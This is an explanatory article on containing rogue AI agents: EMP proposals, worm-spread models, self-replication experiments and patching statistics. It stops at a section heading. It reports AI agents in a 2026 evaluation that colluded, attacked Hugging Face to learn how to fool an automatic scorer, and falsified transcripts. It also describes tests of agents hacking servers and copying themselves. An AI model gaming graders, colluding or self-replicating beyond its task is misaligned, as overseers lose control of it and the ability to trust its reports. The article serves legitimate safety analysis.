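# Distributed protective infrastructure against rogue AI agents: electromagnetic shutdown devices, hardened networks and other ways to contain them

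## The proposal and the argument for it

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Distributed protective infrastructure is equipment and rules that many governments and companies set up in advance so that they can find and stop the computers running such an agent. Much of it is ordinary, such as networks with fewer security holes and cloud accounts that the provider can close. The unusual part is a device that disables a computer with a burst of radio energy.

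In June 2022, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed an "AI immune system" in an online post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets, would become much more secure, and a distributed network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down "any tech infrastructure appearing to be running rogue AI agents". An electromagnetic pulse is a short burst of radio energy that upsets or damages electronics. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces one over a vast area, but a non-nuclear device affects only nearby equipment, so the proposal relies on a network of them.

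Critch described the idea in one sentence of the post. He then said it needed far more detail and asked readers to suppose, for the sake of argument, that it would be enough to make the world safe. He did not estimate how many emitters the network would need or how far each would reach, or say what evidence would trigger an emitter.

Two months earlier, in April 2022, Critch had argued for such devices more directly. He wrote that humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware, such as "broadly and rapidly deployable non-nuclear EMPs", and keep them for emergencies. He was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, and gave two examples of emergencies: an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, and an irresponsible nation that is developing AGI unsafely. He preferred weapons against hardware because alternatives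 such as explosives or mass manipulation campaigns do more collateral damage. But he insisted that the companies developing AGI should not be planning to build these weapons themselves.

In April Critch described equipment that responders could bring to an emergency, but by June he was describing equipment already installed next to the world's computers that acts on how they appear. A standing network would respond faster, but it would also threaten every hospital and bank that shares a building or a city block with a suspect machine. The April example of the careless nation also goes well beyond stopping rogue agents, because a government's official AI project is not a rogue agent, and a pulse that disabled its data centres would be an attack on a state.

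### One actor or many

Critch's June post was a reply to *AGI Ruin*, published twelve days earlier by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that the chips on which AI runs are everywhere and that knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to do it too. An agreement among the leaders to hold back would only delay the day when someone does. He concluded that the first group with an AGI has to use it for a "pivotal act", one powerful enough to stop anybody else from building a dangerous AGI.

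His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which microscopic machines destroy every graphics processing unit on Earth, the chips that do most AI computing. Yudkowsky says that he does not advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real act would need. He explained the choice of example in September 2021, in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. He said the act he really had in mind would be easier to carry out safely but just as unacceptable to politicians. He used a stand-in so that he could tell anyone who was outraged that he had no plan to do it.

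The meaning of "pivotal act" loosened as the phrase spread. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked the term up from context after 2020 and never read the definition, which covers only actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Critch uses the term for a single world-changing act by a single person, institution or AI system, large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

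Critch objects to one actor bringing about the whole change of path, not to the change itself. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the immune system on the world, but Critch would call it a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each did part of the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. The finished network could be the same in both cases.

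Critch's April post bears on who should build the infrastructure. It rebuts an argument that he said he had heard from dozens of people. The argument is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers take extreme care, and that if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the danger, including the danger from other projects, but he would say that "the world" lets them continue, not "the first group". If stopping them is the world's job, it doesn't follow that the first group should destroy their hardware. In his view, a company will probably have built other surprising systems before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who doubted the danger and who can then help to regulate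 it.

Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Rival laboratories that fear sabotage will race harder and cut more corners. The laboratory planning the act has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies' property, and its chief executive has to worry that they might steal its own technology. An AI that carries out the attack might also be deceiving its owners. Critch argues that a distributed process avoids much of this because it changes the world piece by piece, so nobody has to fear a sudden move by one laboratory.

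Yudkowsky was unpersuaded both times. In reply to the April post, he said the idea sounded impossible in real life and suggested that, as a warm-up, its supporters get governments to ban gain-of-function research, the laboratory work that makes germs more dangerous, which ought to be far simpler. Under the June post, he complained that proposals sound less frightening when they are vague, and asked who would run the emitters. His complaint is fair. "Burn all GPUs" sounds monstrous partly because it is specific, and a worldwide network that can wreck any computer on suspicion might sound no better once somebody wrote down the details.

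Another commenter argued that every extra actor and step gives a plan one more way to fail, and that delay hurts careful developers most, since they are already slower than careless ones. The commenter noted that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. A slow, cautious process involving many actors might likewise be safer only in the first sense. Whether it is depends largely on how suddenly dangerous AI arrives, which the two camps already disagreed about before they discussed emitters.

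Some later work supports Critch on the narrower point about coordination. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He concluded that such actions are risky and probably insufficient, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. He left out high-powered microwave attacks, which are similar to Critch's pulses, because a first look suggested that they would be hard to scale to the whole globe. Installing a network in advance is one way to address that problem, but somebody would have to pay for a very large amount of destructive equipment and guard it through all the years when it isn't needed.

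Critch argues that many actors should build the immune system if anyone does. None of this shows that it would work, and he says he is not predicting success.

### What a running agent needs

Whether the network could work depends partly on what there is to shut down. An AI agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text or images and produces a response. Training stores the model's abilities in a file of numbers called its weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model. The largest models need a group of specialised AI chips, usually in a data centre, because a trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, most of which has to be kept in fast memory. Smaller and weaker models run on one good graphics card.

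A model alone can only produce answers. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, counts everything that engineers build around the model as part of the agent. The harness sends the model a task, the model replies with a next step, such as a command to run or a web page to open, and the harness carries out the step and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Writers at the United Nations University point out that a strong model can do badly on long tasks without a harness that keeps its memory in order, and that a weaker model with a good harness can be more dependable.

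Most organisations rent the computers their agents run on. They do this over the internet from cloud companies, which keep data centres full of machines and bill customers by use. To rent a machine or log in to one, a person or program needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key that works like one. An agent with somebody else's credentials can do whatever that person could do, and the cloud company may mistake the agent for the customer.

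An escaped agent could be in one of two situations. In the first, only its harness has moved to a hijacked computer, and every request still goes to the developer's data centre, where the weights are. The developer can then stop the agent by refusing the requests. In the second, the agent has also obtained the weights and can run the model on hijacked or rented chips, so the developer can no longer cut it off. Physical shutdown matters most in the second situation.

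Even then the agent still needs electricity and hardware with enough memory to run on. It needs a network connection to reach new machines or do much harm at a distance. Unless it steals everything, it also needs accounts, or money to pay for them. Nearly all of these belong to someone, such as a power company, an internet provider, a cloud company, a bank or the owner of a hijacked office computer. Any of them might be able to cut the agent off if they knew about it.

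### Six premises

Defending against rogue AI agents was a thought experiment in 2022. It became less of one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The usual response to such events is better security and cooperation. But Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubted that cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough against powerful AI, and thought the remaining options were extreme, including a massive defence system. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a more hopeful reason for building defences. If people could stop a powerful AI when it tries to do harm, it would matter less where it came from. The same defences would work against a system that escaped by accident and one that a criminal or hostile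 government released, whereas careful training at one company protects only against that company's own mistakes.

Critch never set out his case as a list of premises. It rests on at least these six.

1. Rogue agents depend on hardware that people can reach. An agent is a program, and a program stops when its computer stops. This would cease to help if an agent controlled machines that it could power, repair and defend by itself. Vermeer's worst case is close to that: an AI that can survive without human maintainers. "Reach" also has a political side, since a machine in a country that refuses to take part is out of reach in practice.

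2. People can slow the agents' spread. A network that disables a hundred machines an hour is losing if the agent takes over two hundred. The much more secure internet in Critch's sentence does its work here, though the emitters get all the attention.

3. People can recognise them. Critch's network acts on computers "appearing" to run rogue agents, and commenters at once asked what that appearance would be. How would a monitor tell a rogue agent from a human hacker, a spy agency, or a security researcher probing a system with permission? In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as one of their main needs.

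4. Someone can disable the machines in time. An electromagnetic pulse is one way to do it. Cutting the power or closing a cloud account may be quicker, and both leave the computer intact.

5. Someone may lawfully order it. The machines will often belong to people who have done nothing wrong and whose computers the agent has hijacked, and many of them will be abroad.

6. The network does less harm than it prevents. On the harm side are false alarms, accidents, and the chance that a government, a criminal or the agent itself takes control of the emitters. These costs begin on the day the network starts running, and the benefit comes only if a rogue agent appears that nothing gentler could stop.

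If all six premises hold, states and companies have good reason to build the network. It fails as a defence if rogue agents spread too fast or look like everything else on the internet. It could also work as a defence and still be a bad idea, because nobody has the authority to use it or because it would do more damage than the agents would. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 26 per cent.

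The premises are not independent, and most are matters of degree. Better ordinary security slows an agent's spread, which gives people more time to check an alarm before they act on it, making false alarms rarer and lawful decisions easier. A network that fires without waiting for a human decision may catch an agent sooner, but it will also destroy more equipment the agent isn't using. None of the premises is about radio energy, so if the emitters turn out to be useless, a more modest network of breakers, account controls and agreed procedures could still satisfy all six.

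The following sections cover the premises one by one, starting with how fast an agent could spread and what it would take to contain it.

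## What it would take to contain a spreading agent

Containment means keeping a rogue agent off new machines and stopping the number of running copies from growing. Eradication means removing every copy, including stored weights that someone could use to restart the agent. Delay only slows the agent's spread, which gives people time to take other measures.

Removing almost every copy of an agent doesn't contain it if the remaining copies can still spread. Suppose an agent runs on 10,000 hijacked machines and doubles its numbers every three days, and defenders clean 9,999 of them. The last copy needs about 13 doublings to get back to 10,000, so the cleanup sets the agent back roughly 40 days. If the surviving copy is instead a weights file on an unplugged disk, the defenders have contained the agent, since a stored file does nothing by itself. But they haven't eradicated it, because anyone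 who plugs in the disk and runs the file can start the outbreak again.

Eradicating an agent is nearly hopeless when it runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. Many people run the same file for ordinary purposes, so defenders can't simply find and delete it. The rogue agent differs from harmless copies only in its harness and instructions, which can be tiny. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online post, describes agents whose whole character is stored in text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent can spread without copying any weights, as long as it can connect the text to a model somewhere.

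Researchers at the AI company Anthropic seem to have accepted this. In October 2026 they wrote that people should make systems harder for agents to spread through but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*). Containment is therefore the more realistic goal, and it depends on where the agent can run.

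### Where an agent can run

An escaped agent could hijack machines, rent them with stolen or earned money, or run at the expense of people who don't know they are hosting it.

An agent could run on hijacked machines that are individually weak. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. This arrangement is fragile because cleaning one box removes a piece of the model, so the agent has to replace the piece or keep spares.

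An agent that rents computing power needs money. It could offer its work on a freelancing site, or use stolen logins to run on a commercial AI service at somebody else's expense, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, analyses agents that gather resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents, but gave low priority to a specific test threshold for the threat. METR preferred to test general abilities such as adapting to new conditions.

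Unwitting hosts are people or companies whose accounts or services an agent uses without their noticing. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes an agent that moves to an outside cloud provider and runs on a machine without the paying customer's knowledge. Most such hosts would presumably help if told, so the hard part is finding them.

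### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use a simple model of infectious disease that also works for a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Each infected machine infects *b* others a day if nothing gets in its way. Defenders clear a share *c* of the infected machines each day. A share *h* of all machines is immune, so the same share of the agent's attempts fails. Each infected machine therefore adds *b*(1−*h*) new ones a day, while the outbreak loses a share *c*. The outbreak dies out when

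*b*(1−*h*)/*c* < 1.

Defenders clear an infected machine after 1/*c* days on average, so this ratio is the average number of machines it infects before then. If the ratio is below one, the number of infected machines falls.

If *b* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.2, an infected machine lasts five days and infects 0.7 others a day, so the ratio is 3.5 when no machines are immune. To bring the ratio down to one, defenders have to make 1 − 1/3.5, or about 71 per cent, of all machines immune. The table covers ten days, starting with 100 infected machines and assuming that infected machines remain a small part of the network.

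| Share immune (*h*) | Ratio | Infected machines after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | about 5,800 |
| 50% | 1.75 | about 400 |
| 71.4% | 1 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.7 | about 54 |
| 90% | 0.35 | about 25 |

Protecting half the machines leaves defenders with far fewer infected machines on the tenth day, but it doesn't contain this agent. Defenders could then contain it by raising *c* above 0.35, which means finding and cleaning a typical infected machine in less than three days. Better ordinary security raises *h*, and software that removes infections raises *c*.

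Neither is much use against an agent that rents its computers. It doesn't break into machines, so it can grow even if every machine is immune, as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run. A cloud company can raise *c* by closing the agent's account, but it first has to recognise that the customer is an agent.

The model also treats *h* as fixed, which is reasonable for a worm with a fixed set of tricks, but an AI agent can look for new ones. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI worm broke in through three security flaws after reading public warnings about them. The flaws had become public only after the worm's AI model was trained. In the worked example, an agent facing 75 per cent immunity has a ratio of 0.875 and dies out. If it finds a flaw that lowers immunity to 65 per cent, the ratio rises to 1.225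 and the agent spreads again.

Two more simplifications make containment look easier than it is. Defenders can't start clearing machines until they notice the agent, and at *b* = 0.7 a single infected machine becomes about 1,700 if the agent goes unnoticed for two weeks. National averages also hide weak spots. If 80 per cent of a country's machines are immune but only 20 per cent of those in its hospitals are, the agent dies out nationally but keeps spreading inside the hospital network, where its ratio is 2.8. Gulf News notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software.

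### How fast earlier worms spread

The Morris worm of 1988 reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 devices then on the network, according to IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate ‘new kind of cyberattack’* (2024). Later worms spread much faster. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, according to measurements by David Moore, Colleen Shannon and Jeffery Brown. In January 2003, Slammer infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to organise a response.

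*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon, Geoffrey Voelker and Stefan Savage, examines how quickly defenders would have to act to contain a worm. It simulates a worm like Code Red and two ways of stopping it in the network, either by blocking all traffic from the addresses of infected machines or by filtering out traffic that contains the worm's code. To keep the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day, defenders had to start blocking addresses within about 20 minutes, or filtering within about two hours. Filtering allows more time because one filter stops every copy, whereas a list of addresses is out of date as soon as the worm infects another machine. These figures assume the whole internet takes part. The paper concludes that against realistic worms a system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the paths between vulnerable machines.

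An AI worm that carries its own model would be far larger than earlier worms. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. The weights of a capable open model can take up 100 gigabytes, about 270 million times as much, and would need over two hours to cross a 100-megabit connection. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double in days rather than seconds. Defenders would have far longer to respond than they had against Code Red, if they noticed the worm.

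They might well notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new machine to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports similar doubts from other security experts. An agent trying to hide has to copy itself more slowly, which lowers *b*. But this objection is much weaker for agents that download a public model from its usual source, as some did in tests, or that spread as text files and use a model running elsewhere.

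Containment also depends on how quickly defenders install patches. Guan and colleagues point out that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that did enormous damage in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Having a week to respond to a slow worm won't help if most defenders take a month to install a patch.

### Tests of AI agents

Over about two years, researchers have moved from testing separate steps of self-replication to testing the whole chain. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that covered getting resources, stealing weights, installing them on a new computer and staying there. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly. Another group showed in the same year that an open model could copy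 itself in 70 per cent of attempts when given access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the two abilities together. Their agent had to break into a server, copy over a model's weights along with a harness, and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Over a similar period OpenAI's models went from 0 to 33 per cent. These models could not reach their own weights, so they installed copies of an open model. A small open model running on a single data-centre chip also reached 33 per cent when copying itself.

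In a further test, that small model spread by itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine and started a new copy there. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no other defences, and O'Reilly likened such test environments to "soft jelly". The chain was also unreliable. When a larger open model attacked the three kinds of server separately, it succeeded in 19, 9 and 6 per cent of runs. An agent with one try at each, and no help between them, would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. But real worms get more than one try. *b* depends on how many attempts a copy makes in a day multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, and five attempts a day at 19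 per cent would already give almost one new machine a day.

Guan and colleagues ran their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household devices. The worm used a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. When it took over a machine with such a processor, it ran the model there and used it to process requests from copies on weaker machines. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network. That is growth of about 55 per cent a day, close to the 50 per cent in the worked example with no immune machines. But the researchers had planted common security flaws on all the machines and nobody was trying to remove the worm, so the experiment provides evidence about *b* but very little about *h* or *c*.

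In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported the newest test, which was simpler still. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. According to Nolan, GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but failed to combine them. The researchers estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. It may matter more that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, since an agent may then not need a separate plan for each device.

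Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, sharply criticised this research, pointing out that the experimenters' own software launched the agents and told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He is right that the experiments don't show a worm spreading in the wild. The instruction to spread is a weaker objection, since a criminal could give the same one. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where a much stronger model could run.

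METR looked at the strongest models inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down. In terms of the model, these deployments could not yet survive a high *c*.

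### The break-in at Hugging Face

A few months later a large group of agents did escape from a test. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and one set up a message board there. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours.

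METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what followed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

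METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and didn't have every message. Their numbers are therefore approximate, but nobody disputes that the agents they were investigating cooperated on a large scale.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, adds that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, and that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see how much they could do. Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra told Gulf News that the security was extremely lax and that the agents did exactly what their training had rewarded.

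The swarm grew without the kind of copying seen in the laboratory tests. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, they found the board, and many joined in. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's side throughout, so the company could have stopped all of them by ending their runs, and an electromagnetic pulse would have added nothing. Most of the activity did stop when many runs ended early on 12 July, though METR doesn't know why they ended then. Nobody at OpenAI noticed that 700 agents were attacking another company and shut them down, and even a perfect off switch leaves *c* at zero until someone uses it.

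In an earlier lapse of this kind, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, Franzen reports, and researchers have found at least ten other websites that OpenAI agents used in a similar way. The wiki hosted the agents' conversations without its owners' knowledge, but the agents themselves ran elsewhere.

### Could agents take over the internet?

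In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under shared control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He described the scenario as a worry and gave few details of how it would happen.

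Many security experts thought an AI takeover of the internet far-fetched. Misra argued, in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that the internet is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different makers running different software, and "no central switch to flip". This is a strong argument that a worm relying on one flaw could not take over the internet, but it is weaker for an agent that works out a new attack for each machine, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on three quite different kinds of system. However, their network had 33 machines, while the internet has billions of devices, many maintained by competent people. Diversity will probably slow an adaptive agent considerably but not stop it.

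The other main objection concerns computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that an AI takeover would seem more realistic if models could replicate on other systems, but that smart models need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, sees a related limit on AI swarms, which he calls "a clear leash". An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it exists, but an AI swarm needs either a commercial model, whose provider can cut it off, or computing power that somebody has to pay for.

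Hardware does limit where the strongest models can run. Nolan reports that some may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as the model on the TV boxes. At the same rate of 15 boxes for every 26 billion parameters, one copy would need nearly 2,900 boxes, and would probably run far too slowly to be useful. It would run much better in a data centre, and there are few enough data centres for governments and companies to watch.

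It doesn't contain small models nearly as well. Hijacked machines cost the agent nothing, and there are plenty of them. The Kimwolf botnet, which has not been reported to run an AI model of its own, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. That many boxes could hold about 120,000 copies of the TV-box model. The copies would be slow and not very clever, and it is unclear whether they would be dangerous, but no provider could switch them off.

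Amodei's wording also sets too high a threshold for alarm. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an incident "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and that he worries more about an out-of-control AI causing an industrial accident. An agent that controlled one in a thousand internet-connected devices would be far from taking over the internet, but it would still have millions of machines.

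## Making the internet harder to break into

Critch's proposal calls for an internet that is "way more secure", which in the spread model means a higher *h*, the immune share. He didn't define the phrase. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked whether it meant that AIs with superhuman security skills had rewritten the world's systems to be "formally unhackable", even by Rowhammer, an attack that exploits physical weaknesses in memory chips.

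Most people who talk about better security mean something more modest. They may mean software with fewer known flaws, software that engineers have proved free of a whole class of flaw, or a system that keeps working after an attacker has taken over part of it. After a break-in, a hospital with old software and good backups might reopen the next morning, while a fully updated hospital without good backups could still be unable to operate.

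### Finding and repairing flaws

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software's makers meant to prevent. Finding one used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI has made it much less work.

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Each task cost about $152 on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent, according to DARPA.

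The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C code, and these were harder to repair. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of those in C, an older language used to write much of the internet's basic software.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to search their own software for flaws. After about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

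Anthropic also searches open-source software, which is public code that volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) lists the following running totals as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

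Of the reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers have released patches for about one in eight reported flaws.

Critics think even that overstates the progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added between early September and early November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the gap to different counting methods. VulnCheck counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

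The broader count shows faster progress than VulnCheck does, but patching is still too slow. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the count at 421 in September, which means maintainers released about 200 patches in two months. At that pace they would need more than three years to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported, though they would need less time if many of the reports turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

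Some reported vulnerabilities are clearly invalid or less severe than claimed. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool used by many programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's figure that 94.2 per cent of findings were valid covers only those reviewed by outside firms, about a sixth of the total, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

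Checking and repairing software still depends on a small number of people. Of 23 critical open-source projects in Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, 11 have only one or two maintainers. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the web's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

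Money and staff do help. Companies repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Anthropic tool, largely because they were fixing code they owned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a project that has repaired more than 400 flaws in widely used Java libraries since June. Much of Lightwell's work is adapting fixes to the old versions that businesses still run, because a bank, for example, can't always install the newest version of a library without breaking the programs that rely on it.

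### From the patch to the machine

A patch protects a computer only once somebody installs it. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches that tracks how quickly organisations fix the flaws on an official US list of those that attackers are already using. In 2025 the median time to patch such a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Security Point Break (2026) reports that between 60 and 70 per cent were still open a week after detection.

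*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports figures from Abbasi's employer, Qualys, a security company that supplied the data and sells products for this problem. Qualys counts each appearance of a flaw on a system separately. Four weeks after a flaw joined the official list, 35 per cent of its appearances were still open, up from 27 per cent the year before, and about 9 per cent seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Defenders closed more flaws than in any earlier year, but the number of open flaws grew by 78 per cent.

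These figures can roughly stand in for *h* in the spread model. If the agent from the worked example, with its starting ratio of 3.5, relies on a single listed flaw and 35 per cent of machines are still open after four weeks, the ratio is about 1.2 and the agent keeps spreading. With 27 per cent open, the ratio is about 0.95 and the agent dies out, so an eight-point slip in routine maintenance would be enough to let it spread.

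The last 9 per cent still matters if the agent knows more than one flaw. If five flaws each remained open on a different random 9 per cent of machines, about 38 per cent of machines would be open to at least one, and the ratio would be back above 1.3. In practice the same neglected computers probably lack all five patches, so the real share is between 9 and 38 per cent. Qualys's data also cover only organisations that scan for flaws, and household gadgets are probably less well patched.

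Patching can't help until a patch exists, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* finds that attackers increasingly strike before then. Companies also can't install every update immediately, because they test for bad ones, which can do as much damage as an attack, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed.

Manufacturers eventually stop patching old routers, firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network, but the equipment keeps working, so its owners have little reason to replace it. In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) that hackers working for governments use such devices to reach the newer, supported systems behind them. CISA has given US civilian agencies 12 to 18 months to replace theirs, according to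 Paganini's *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices* (2026).

These devices limit how high *h* can go. If a fifth of all machines no longer receive updates, at most 80 per cent can be immune to a flaw that somebody discovers in those machines tomorrow, however careful everyone else is. The limit falls as people find more flaws. CISA's order binds only federal agencies, and nobody has the authority to order millions of households to throw away a cheap TV box that still works.

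### Software without whole classes of flaw

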